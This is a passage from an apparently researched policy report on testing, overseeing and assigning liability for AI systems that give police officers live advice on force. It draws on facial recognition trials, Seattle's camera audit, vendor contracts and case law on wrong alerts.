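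Injuries are harder to hide, but they also depend on the person's health and on what he falls against. If officers switch from wrestling people to using Tasers, injuries could decrease even as serious force becomes more common.

Complaints are a worse measure. Dube and colleagues planned to use them as a main outcome in Chicago but moved them to an appendix. The department entered complaints late, and the researchers couldn't tell which came from the public and which from inside the department. People who distrust the police may also never complain, so a low count can reflect distrust.

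People can rate video of many encounters that involve no force, which gives a trial much more data. But better-rated behaviour may not lead to better outcomes, as in the Virginia Beach training trial. The Nairobi clinics had a similar result over 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software. Yet 3.8% of those clinicians' patients later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. In a police trial, raters would also hear the system's messages on the recording and know which group they were watching, unless someone removed the messages first.

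A reasonable main outcome is all force above a simple hold, with injuries to the public and to officers reported alongside it. Researchers should publish that choice in a plan before the trial starts. Dube and colleagues wrote such plans, so readers can tell that complaints were dropped as a main outcome and that officer injuries were added later.

### When the records change

The officers in the trial also write the force reports, and those with the system may want it to look good or bad. Chicago counts each use of force against every officer involved, so a trained officer can't have it recorded only against an untrained partner. Researchers should also check a random sample of recordings from both groups for unreported force. Ambulance records would provide a further check.

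The tool can change the records. Software that finds unreported force in footage would raise recorded force in the group that uses it, even if officers had become gentler. The doctors in Nairobi judged care from written notes, and the software prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the fall in errors may reflect better notes rather than better care.

North Yorkshire's trial had this problem too. The police wanted to teach officers at the largest station in the training group how to record mental health incidents, although two of the trial's outcomes depended on those records. Scantlebury and colleagues couldn't prevent this, so they added recording to the course. The trial's clearest result was that trained stations tagged more incidents as related to mental health, but it is hard to know how much of that came from the added instruction on recording.

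Departments also change their own definitions of force. Chicago replaced its categories of force in 2020, so Dube and colleagues couldn't compare force before and after the training. A department should keep its categories unchanged until the trial ends.

A system can appear to make stops safer when it only makes them less frequent. If officers find the messages annoying and stop 20% fewer people, force may fall by about 20% without any change in how officers treat the people they do stop. Dube and colleagues checked for this and found no fall in an index of traffic stops, recovered guns, warrants and other activity. A software trial should report the number of encounters, as well as force per officer and per encounter.

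### Counting errors after launch

A successful trial doesn't guarantee that the system will keep working. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change and retire models in routine use, so police departments can't simply copy what hospitals do.

Testers first have to decide what to divide the errors by. Verdict, a technology news site, reports two error rates for the same set of London facial recognition trials. The police got 0.1% by dividing the wrong matches by all the faces scanned, while University of Essex researchers got 81% by dividing them by the matches reported. A department should publish both rates, because the 81% is more useful to an officer who has just received an alert and the 0.1% is more useful to someone walking past the camera.

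False alarms are easier to count than misses. Essex Police publishes the alerts, incorrect alerts and arrests from each facial recognition deployment, but not how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. The force had reported only one false match in more than 383,000 attempts. In the Cambridge test, however, which used actors whose identities the researchers knew, the system missed about half of the people on the watchlist.

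Watching a random sample of recordings is a poor way to find missed weapons. With the hypothetical detector that catches 90% of guns, about one in 2,000 encounters without an alert would contain a missed gun, so a reviewer who watched 500 of them would probably find none. It would be quicker to check whether the software flagged each weapon that officers recover when it appeared on video. Staff can also carry dummy weapons past cameras in a closed training area. Neither method finds weapons that nobody noticed, so the department should describe its count of misses as a minimum.

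Near-miss reports can fill some of the gaps. An officer who hears "Caller has found the knife" and then sees a knife in the man's hand should be able to report it in a minute, without facing discipline. The man may not know that software was involved, so the department should tell people when a message from the system preceded force against them, and ask for their account.

### Results by group

When errors are rare, it is difficult to tell whether one group gets most of them. Even with a watchlist of 180,000, the National Physical Laboratory found only three people with false alerts at the setting Essex uses. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, but with so few cases, the test was very unlikely to detect one. At a more sensitive setting, which produced more false alerts, the difference was significant.

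In the Cambridge test, four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the actors. If everyone were equally likely to be misidentified, a result at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. This justifies collecting more data but is not enough to state a precise disparity. For weapon alerts, a department should publish the number of errors for each group and report "unknown" where there are too few to judge, rather than treat a lack of evidence as proof of equal treatment.

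### Retesting and suspension

A test result applies only to the version of the software tested and the conditions of the test. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, pointed out that Essex Police had justified its original plans for the sensitivity setting with a test of a different company's product. Systems built on language models can also change without a new purchase. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that suppliers release new models, while customers change the model's instructions and the documents it searches. After any such change, the department should run a fixed set of recordings through the system and compare the results with the previous version's. It should withhold some of those recordings from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the software to pass. A new model should then spend several weeks in shadow mode.

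Essex Police provides a useful example of suspending a live system. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, confirms that the force had paused live facial recognition before the regulator's audit. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the force stopped after receiving the Cambridge results, asked the supplier for improvements and waited for the National Physical Laboratory's replay test. It then restarted at the same setting.

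The force deserves credit for stopping. But the Cambridge researchers had suggested a lower setting, and the force had to decide how to weigh two conflicting studies after it had seen both. It does not report repeating the street test, the one that had gone badly. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that the supplier announced no false matches in 353,000 faces after the restart. That is good news about false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the system now finds more than half of the people it is meant to find.

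A suspension rule for live messages should name both the trigger and the test for restarting. The department should switch off a type of message when its error rate passes the written limit, when the results for any group fall below the limit, or when the supplier changes the software without notice. After a death or serious injury, the department should suspend every type of message officers received in that encounter until someone has examined the log, because waiting for a statistical pattern could mean waiting for another death. To restart, the system must pass the kind of test it failed. Officers also need to know at the start of a shift that the messages are off, since an officer who expects a message when a knife is found may not ask the dispatcher.

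## Who should set the rules and who answers for errors

Essex Police chose its own facial recognition software, decided how to weigh two conflicting tests of it, and decided when to resume using it. By default, a police department that buys an AI system to advise officers in real time would make the same kinds of decisions, and it might then investigate itself after an alert led to a shooting. Other bodies could take over some of these decisions.

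| Candidate | What it knows best | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Police chief | Local calls, staffing and officers | Usually a mayor, council or other elected official |
| Legislature | What voters across a state or country will accept | Voters |
| City council | Local complaints and the budget | Local voters |
| Courts | The details of a single case, after the event | Higher courts and, in many US states, voters |
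| Civilian board | Complaints, and whatever records it can obtain | Whoever appoints it |
| Vendor | How the software works and how often it fails | Shareholders and customers |
| Officers' union | What the tool is like to use on a shift | Its members |
| Affected communities | What a wrong alert does to the person it describes | No one, since no single body speaks for them |

A police chief can change a rule overnight, and some use that power well. In 2019 Camden County's police in New Jersey adopted a use-of-force policy they had drafted with the Policing Project. But chiefs also want the technology they have bought to succeed. Alvarez (2026), in *Redmond Police secretly implemented AI mass surveillance*, accuses police in Redmond, Washington, of connecting more than 115 cameras to Axon's Fusus platform without properly informing the public. Fusus lets staff write rules that trigger live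 alerts, such as one for a "person in blue coat". The city council heard that the camera upgrade "does not add new surveillance capability". The accusation comes from a small local outlet, and a committee memo did mention the new control room, so "secretly" may be too strong. Even so, that briefing would have given councillors little reason to ask about live alerts.

Legislatures can bind every department at once, as California's did with its rule on deadly force, but they rarely revise a statute, while a vendor can change its software every month. Courts are even slower; the Supreme Court ruled on the killing of Ashtian Barnes nine years after it happened. Judges can also supervise a department directly, as Westside Seattle's *Seattle enters new era of police oversight as 13-Year federal supervision ends* describes, but only after serious failures.

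Police unions can override other bodies through their contracts. Seattle's police union negotiated a contract in 2018 that weakened parts of the city's 2017 accountability law, and the federal judge supervising the department objected. A union would have some reasonable demands about live advice, such as a promise that ignoring a prompt is not misconduct in itself. It could also bargain for limits on who may read the log, which would be harder to defend.

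Civilian boards mostly advise. The Seattle Community Police Commission, for example, reviewed a draft policy that covered the real-time crime centre and recommended changes, according to its *CPC January Newsletter* (2026). Residents without any official role also raise questions that experts may skip. In the Milwaukee crime-mapping study by Haque and colleagues, officers suggested ways to improve the tool, while community members questioned whether its purpose was right.

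### Companies that write the rules

Many American departments buy their policy manuals from Lexipol, a private company founded in California. Law professors Ingrid Eagly and Joanna Schwartz reported in 2018 that more than 3,000 public safety agencies in 35 states used its policies, including as many as 95% of California's law enforcement agencies. Buying a manual makes sense for a department with 20 officers and no lawyer, because Lexipol updates the text when the law changes.

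Lexipol markets its manuals as a way to reduce legal risk, which is a different aim from reducing force. In a later article, Eagly and Schwartz described the company as an influential opponent of stricter force policies and found that its manuals omitted common reforms such as mandatory de-escalation. Lexipol's defenders argue that a policy stricter than the law gives people who sue the police an extra standard to hold officers to. Departments can edit the manuals, but many have no one with the time or expertise to do it.

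A vendor's default alert threshold could spread in the same way. If a thousand departments leave it unchanged, one company will have decided for all of them how many people officers may wrongly suspect for each extra weapon they find. The ACLU warns more generally against putting for-profit companies at the centre of police departments, where they could exploit their access to police data.

Axon set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018 to try to address such worries. The board had one clear early success in 2019 when, according to the Policing Project, Axon agreed at the board's urging to keep face recognition off its body cameras.

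The board's limits became clear in 2022. Its members voted 8–4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

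Axon's board had seen the plan long before any city council could have, which is the main advantage of a company board. But it could only advise, and the project stopped only after a public resignation, a step members can take only once. Axon then replaced the board with another advisory council. The 2019 promise did not last either, as Edmonton's police began their silent face-matching trial on Axon cameras in December 2025.

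### Asking the council first

More than twenty American cities and counties have surveillance ordinances, which typically require police to describe a new technology publicly and get the council's approval before using it. California's Assembly Bill 481 sets up a similar process for military-style equipment.

Under that process, San Francisco police sought approval for a policy that allowed remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme cases. The city's supervisors approved it 8–3 in November 2022, then reversed the decision after a week of protest. The law forced a public debate that otherwise might not have happened, but the reversal also shows how quickly elected officials can change their minds about lethal force.

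New York's ordinance is weaker because it only requires the police to publish a report. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the department grouped technologies under one report and deployed a new version of its robot dog without public disclosure. A department could add live weapon alerts in the same way, by calling them a feature of its existing body cameras.

Even a careful council can't control a vendor that ignores its customer's instructions. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian board in California, cites a case in which the vendor Flock reactivated a camera that police in Eugene, Oregon, had ordered it to shut down. The department found out from a member of the public. A contract for live advice should therefore let the department check for itself which functions are running, and set a financial penalty if the vendor switches one on without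 permission.

### Seattle's 2026 audit

Seattle has almost every kind of oversight available to an American city, so its real-time crime centre is a good test of whether oversight works. The centre, which uses Fusus, opened in 2025 as a two-year pilot. Before it opened, the city held 17 public meetings and received more than 1,000 comments, according to the Seattle Mayor's Office (2025).

The first serious problems emerged after the cameras were running. The police now use a larger system than the one the public had commented on. KIRO 7's *New report finds Seattle police camera network larger than previously reported* (2026) describes the city's inspector general counting more than 1,300 cameras connected to or registered with the centre. Sundberg (2026), in *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities*, reports that some traffic cameras were streaming through the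 centre without authorisation. According to Through the Static's *OIG analysis of Seattle’s surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026), the inspector general also found that the impact reports behind the approval had not sufficiently considered private cameras.

The mayor, Katie Wilson, had paused new cameras and commissioned a civil-liberties audit from the Policing Project. *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle's Real-Time Crime Center* (KIRO 7, 2026) reports that the 77-page audit made 19 recommendations but took no position on whether the centre should continue. *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools* (Gaitán, 2026) reports that some privacy protections relied on informal procedures rather than written rules. The auditors also wanted a public dashboard showing how police use the system, and *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police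 surveillance video* (FOX 13 Seattle, 2026) mentions a call to fix unlogged AI searches.

*Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (Barnett, 2026) gives the fullest account of the audit. The software searches for objects and clothing, and police told the auditors that a test search for a person in grey trousers and a grey shirt had returned a pigeon. The most contested recommendation was to require a warrant before police trace someone's past movements across the cameras. The auditors made an exception for live incidents in which officers need to prevent physical harm. This exception makes sense, because officers can't wait for a judge while someone is holding a knife, but it also means that the audit's strongest safeguard would not apply to live advice on force.

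The Seattle Police Department (2026) gives an example of live help. An analyst checking on a suspected overdose noticed a man nearby whose clothes matched those of a suspect in an assault two weeks earlier. The analyst alerted patrol cars. Officers confirmed the information before arresting him, which was essential because matching clothes don't prove identity.

*Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that the day after the audit came out, Wilson announced that the expansion would go ahead and that the city planned to adopt many of the recommendations. Civil rights groups called this a betrayal of her campaign promises. The audit had not examined whether the cameras reduce crime, a question the city gave to University of Pennsylvania researchers. PubliCola's *What Is the NYU Policing Project* (2026) reports that Seattle's police chief sat on the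 auditor's advisory board until March. The critical findings suggest that this didn't silence the auditors, but a body that tests live advice should have no such ties. The city should have written the missing rules before adding cameras, because a department has less reason to accept limits once it has the equipment.

### What 30 people in Britain would accept

The British workshop run by Jorgensen and colleagues covered 13 applications of AI, including some that British police already use, such as live facial recognition. The 30 participants worked in mixed groups of police, community representatives and academics, and marked each application as green (low risk), amber (allowed only in specific contexts, with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy).

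Predicting whether an individual will reoffend got the worst ratings. Two of the six groups didn't rate it, and the other four marked it red. They objected to the idea itself, because the records used to train such software reflect past bias and a prediction doesn't help the person stop offending. Jorgensen and colleagues count two other uses as rejected, but the groups were split on both. Advice on whether to continue an investigation got three reds and two ambers, and predicting who will become a victim got two reds and three ambers.

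The groups rated automated review of body-camera footage much more favorably. Four marked it amber and one put it between green and amber. They liked that it adds accountability without replacing a person's work, and wanted it to flag good conduct as well as bad. They also asked for community input and spot checks, and worried that busy supervisors would simply trust the software.

Participants consistently preferred tools that add information over tools that might replace an officer's judgment. This favours telling an officer that a second car is one minute away over showing a threat score. But participants were also uneasy about some information tools. They found machine transcription less acceptable for emergency calls than for lower-stakes recordings, partly because software might misunderstand Black callers. Many live systems would start with a machine transcript of an emergency call.

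The organisers recruited mainly through people already working with police on racial bias, so people who reject any cooperation with the police were missing. All groups considered the uses in the same order, which may have affected later ratings. One of the researchers was also a contractor for London's police. Most British officers don't carry guns, and Jorgensen and colleagues warn against applying the ratings in other countries. They also say that citing their work as support for adopting a technology would be a misuse of it. No group considered live advice on force, so a department would have to hold its own workshop.

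### Which laws reach live advice

Most laws on police AI target facial recognition, profiling or written reports, and few clearly cover an AI system's message to an officer who is deciding whether to use force.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Do they cover live advice on force? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, bans | Most have applied since February 2025 | Only some kinds, such as crime prediction based solely on profiling |
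| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Emergency dispatch clearly, weapon alerts doubtfully |
| US federal AI guidance | Binds federal agencies | Potentially for federal officers, but not for city police |
| California's law on AI-written police reports | In force since January 2026 | No |
| US city surveillance ordinances | Vary by city | Often, if the city treats the alerts as a new technology |
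| UK police guidance | Mostly voluntary | In principle, but with little enforcement |

The EU AI Act is the broadest of these. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including logging, human oversight and, for public bodies, an assessment of the effect on people's rights. These duties were due to apply to police from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them by 16 months (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

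The list of high-risk uses includes software that classifies emergency calls or prioritises dispatch, so an AI summary that determines how urgently police respond to the garden would probably count. The list also includes tools that assess someone's risk of offending or infer emotions from a face or voice. A colour-coded threat rating would probably be high-risk or banned, and "escalation detection" might be high-risk if it relied on tone of voice. A detector that only recognises the shape of a knife doesn't clearly match any item on the list.

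A vendor can't avoid the high-risk classification by pointing out that an officer makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not by itself take a listed use out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The draft exempts some limited functions, such as a "narrow procedural task", which might cover a message about when the second car will arrive.

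In the United States, a White House memorandum from April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but it doesn't bind the local departments that handle most encounters. State laws are narrower. California requires police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft, and Oregon bans facial recognition on body-camera footage. Sundberg notes that a new Washington state law led Seattle to suspend its licence plate readers, while the live cameras stayed on. *Police Tech's PR Problem* (2026), published in City Journal, a magazine that favours police technology, cites a National Policing Institute warning that departments are adopting AI tools far faster than they are adding safeguards.

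According to Jorgensen and colleagues, British forces have a national AI playbook, but only two force records had appeared on the government's algorithm register by 2025, and forces don't have to use the register. General law has been more effective. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never checked for itself whether the software was biased, as its equality duty required. That duty would also apply to a weapon detector. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to London's revised facial recognition policy because the policy limited officers' discretion enough. A British force that wants live alerts should therefore have a written policy and its own test results before it starts.

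### When an officer follows a wrong alert

In the closest American case, from 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car got one digit wrong on the plate of Denise Green's burgundy Lexus and matched it to a stolen grey truck. The photo was too blurred to check, so officers radioed the match to colleagues. A sergeant stopped Green without reading the plate himself, and several officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her.

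A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful, because officers knew the plate reader made mistakes and could have checked the plate. The city later settled for $495,000. The same reasoning would help the man in the garden if the officer pointed a gun at him because of an alert she could easily have checked from behind the car, but it would help him less if he was already running at her.

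In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court considered an anonymous tip that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Officers searched a man who matched the description and found a gun. The Court held that the search was unlawful because an accurate description of the man's appearance didn't show that the caller knew about a gun. An AI alert can likewise identify the right person and location but be unreliable about what the person is holding.

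Courts may be more willing to trust software that has passed a formal test. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug-sniffing dog's certification or training in controlled conditions can be enough for officers to rely on its alert, unless the defence shows otherwise. The justices gave less weight to the dog's record on the street, because an alert that seems false might mean that drugs had been there earlier. Favouring controlled tests is reasonable for dogs but could be a mistake for software. Corsight's facial recognition did far better on recorded footage than on an Essex street, so a court that trusted only the controlled test would overestimate how well the software works on the street.

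If the officer shoots, the court considers what a reasonable officer with her information would have done, so her training matters. An officer who was taught that four out of five alerts are false can't easily argue that a "possible knife" alert was enough to justify shooting. An officer whose department hid the error rate has a better defence, although the man she shot was in the same danger. Departments should teach the error rate even though doing so can weaken an officer's defence, and courts should treat hiding it as the department's fault.

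The officer may also have qualified immunity, an American rule that protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that what they did was unlawful. In *Kisela v. Hughes* (2018), police in Tucson, Arizona, answered a call about a woman hacking at a tree with a kitchen knife. They saw Amy Hughes holding a knife at her side near her roommate, and an officer shot her four times. Hughes survived, and the roommate later said she hadn't felt threatened. The Supreme Court ruled for the officer because no earlier case was similar enough, and it didn't decide whether the shooting was lawful.

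There seems to be no precedent on live AI advice before a shooting, so the first officers sued over it would have a good chance of immunity. Courts can grant immunity without deciding whether the officer broke the law, which could leave the next case without a precedent too. Colorado and New Mexico allow people to sue under state law without facing this defence.

A city can't claim qualified immunity, but under federal civil rights law it pays only if its own policy, custom or seriously deficient training caused the violation. Evidence that the police chief received monthly reports of false alarms and did nothing would help prove that. But if an officer's mistake was reasonable and the city had trained her properly, the family of the person harmed might win nothing in court, even if everyone agrees that the AI's alert was wrong.

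English law also allows a civil claim after a criminal acquittal. In 1998 a Sussex officer shot James Ashley, who was naked and unarmed, during a raid planned on poor intelligence. A criminal court acquitted the officer. In 2008 the House of Lords let the family's civil claim proceed, holding that in a civil case a mistaken belief in the need for self-defence must be reasonable as well as honest.

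Police in London killed Jean Charles de Menezes in 2005 after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. Prosecutors charged no individual officer, but in 2007 a jury convicted the force of a health and safety offence, and the judge fined it £175,000. Prosecuting the force suits errors in live AI advice better than blaming the last person to receive the advice, because the court can examine how the organisation passed information to armed officers. But the fine was small for a force of that size and came from public money.

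### When an officer ignores a correct alert

Suppose the system tells the officer "Caller has found the knife" and she shoots anyway. The message would count heavily against her, but only if she heard it. A log of when the system sent the message wouldn't show whether she did, and even a recording of the earpiece wouldn't prove that she took it in while she was shouting. The department should record whether she acknowledged it, and the dispatcher should repeat important corrections by radio.

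This also gives officers a bad incentive to mute the system, because they would then have less information, and having known less may be safer for them in court. Officers should still be able to mute it, since the noise could get someone killed, but investigators should examine whether an officer who did so had a reason.

If the officer ignores a correct warning and the man stabs his sister, the sister will struggle to bring a federal claim. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), a mother had repeatedly asked Colorado police to enforce a restraining order against her husband, who then killed their three daughters. The Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional right to have the police enforce the order. Some state laws may allow a claim, but many protect police from being sued over decisions like this.

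An injured officer usually can't sue her own department over a withheld warning either, because workers' compensation replaces that right. She might sue the vendor instead. This gives vendors a reason to warn too often, since a court may blame the officer for a false alarm but the vendor for a missed warning.

### What vendors' disclaimers cover

Vendors try to shift this risk to their customers. Axon tells officers to check its policy assistant's answers against the official manual. Its standard sales agreement has capped its liability at roughly what the customer paid for the product, or for a year of the service. A city that signs such a contract may have to pay for most of the harm caused by a faulty alert.

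But a contract between Axon and a city doesn't bind the man in the garden, because he didn't sign it. In the United States, he would struggle to prove that the software was a defective product, since courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The vendor would also argue that the officer's decision, rather than the alert, caused the injury. The lawsuit over the false gun alert at Kenwood High School names the software company Omnilert alongside public bodies, and could show how a court treats these arguments.

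A new EU directive will make liability law clearer by treating software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and vendors can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. The injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume the defect.

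So far, cities have tended to pay for errors involving police AI. In 2024, Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, and agreed that police would not make arrests based on such a match alone. A department buying software that advises officers in real time should refuse a contract that leaves it with all the cost of false alerts, since the vendor is the one that can fix the software.

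### Who gets to see the log

American prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that helps it, including evidence known only to the police. If the man survives and is charged with attacking the officer, a log showing a false "possible knife" could support his account that she panicked. If prosecutors charge the officer instead, the same log could help her show why she believed he was armed. British prosecutors have a similar duty to disclose material that might weaken their case or help the defence.

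Vendors may claim that their error rates or code are trade secrets, but New Jersey courts have resisted such claims. In 2021 an appeals court gave a defendant's experts access to the source code of a DNA analysis program, under an order that protected its secrecy. In 2023 another panel ruled that a man identified with the help of facial recognition was entitled to details of the software, including its error rates. The same disclosure should be required for weapon alerts, and a vendor that refuses should lose the contract.

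The duty to disclose is of little use if nobody kept the records or if they exist only on the vendor's servers. The contract should give the department its own copy of every log, including withheld alerts. The department should keep that copy until all criminal cases, complaints and civil claims have ended. Anyone police used force against should get the relevant part of the log without suing first.

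### Three ways to divide the authority

The simplest arrangement leaves everything to the police department, provided it publishes its rules and test results. Chiefs can act quickly, and evidence from New York suggests that officers change their behaviour when their own department sets a rule and reviews each shooting. But the department would be evaluating a system it had bought itself. An inspector general found Seattle's unauthorised traffic cameras by looking for them, and many smaller cities have no such official.

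A national regulator could instead license each product, as regulators do for medicines. A town with 30 officers can't run a test with thousands of encounters, and a thousand towns shouldn't have to repeat the same one. But a weapon detector's performance depends on local cameras, lighting and the kinds of calls officers attend. Officers and courts might also trust a licensed product more than its local results justify. In the United States, Congress could regulate the products or attach conditions to police grants, but the Constitution limits its power to give local police direct orders.

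The third arrangement splits the decisions. An elected body sets the ratio of harms, which is how many people officers may wrongly suspect of holding a weapon for each real weapon the system helps them notice. Councillors can decide this without understanding the formula, after hearing from both officers and the people most likely to be stopped. The department then writes procedures that respect the ratio, and an independent tester measures whether the system meets it on local footage. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* recommends a similar combination of democratic authorisation and independent testing for footage-review software.

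The danger is that everyone can blame someone else after a shooting. The council can say it only chose the ratio, the tester can say the software passed, and the chief can say the council and the tester had both approved it. San Francisco's vote on robots also suggests that a council might change the ratio after every tragedy.

The split is still the best of the three options, provided that one person is responsible for the whole system. The chief should sign for the system's use and answer publicly for what it does. The tester should be able to suspend it without the chief's consent, and towns could share a tester to save money. The council should change the ratio only after a public hearing and a waiting period of perhaps two months, but anyone with authority to suspend the system should be able to do so immediately.

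None of this would compensate a man shot by an officer who made an honest and reasonable mistake. The city could agree in advance to pay anyone injured by force after a false alert, without requiring proof that the officer or the vendor was at fault. The payments would let the council see the cost of false alerts in its own budget. They might also tempt a department to deny that an alert played any part, so the tester should hold a copy of the log.
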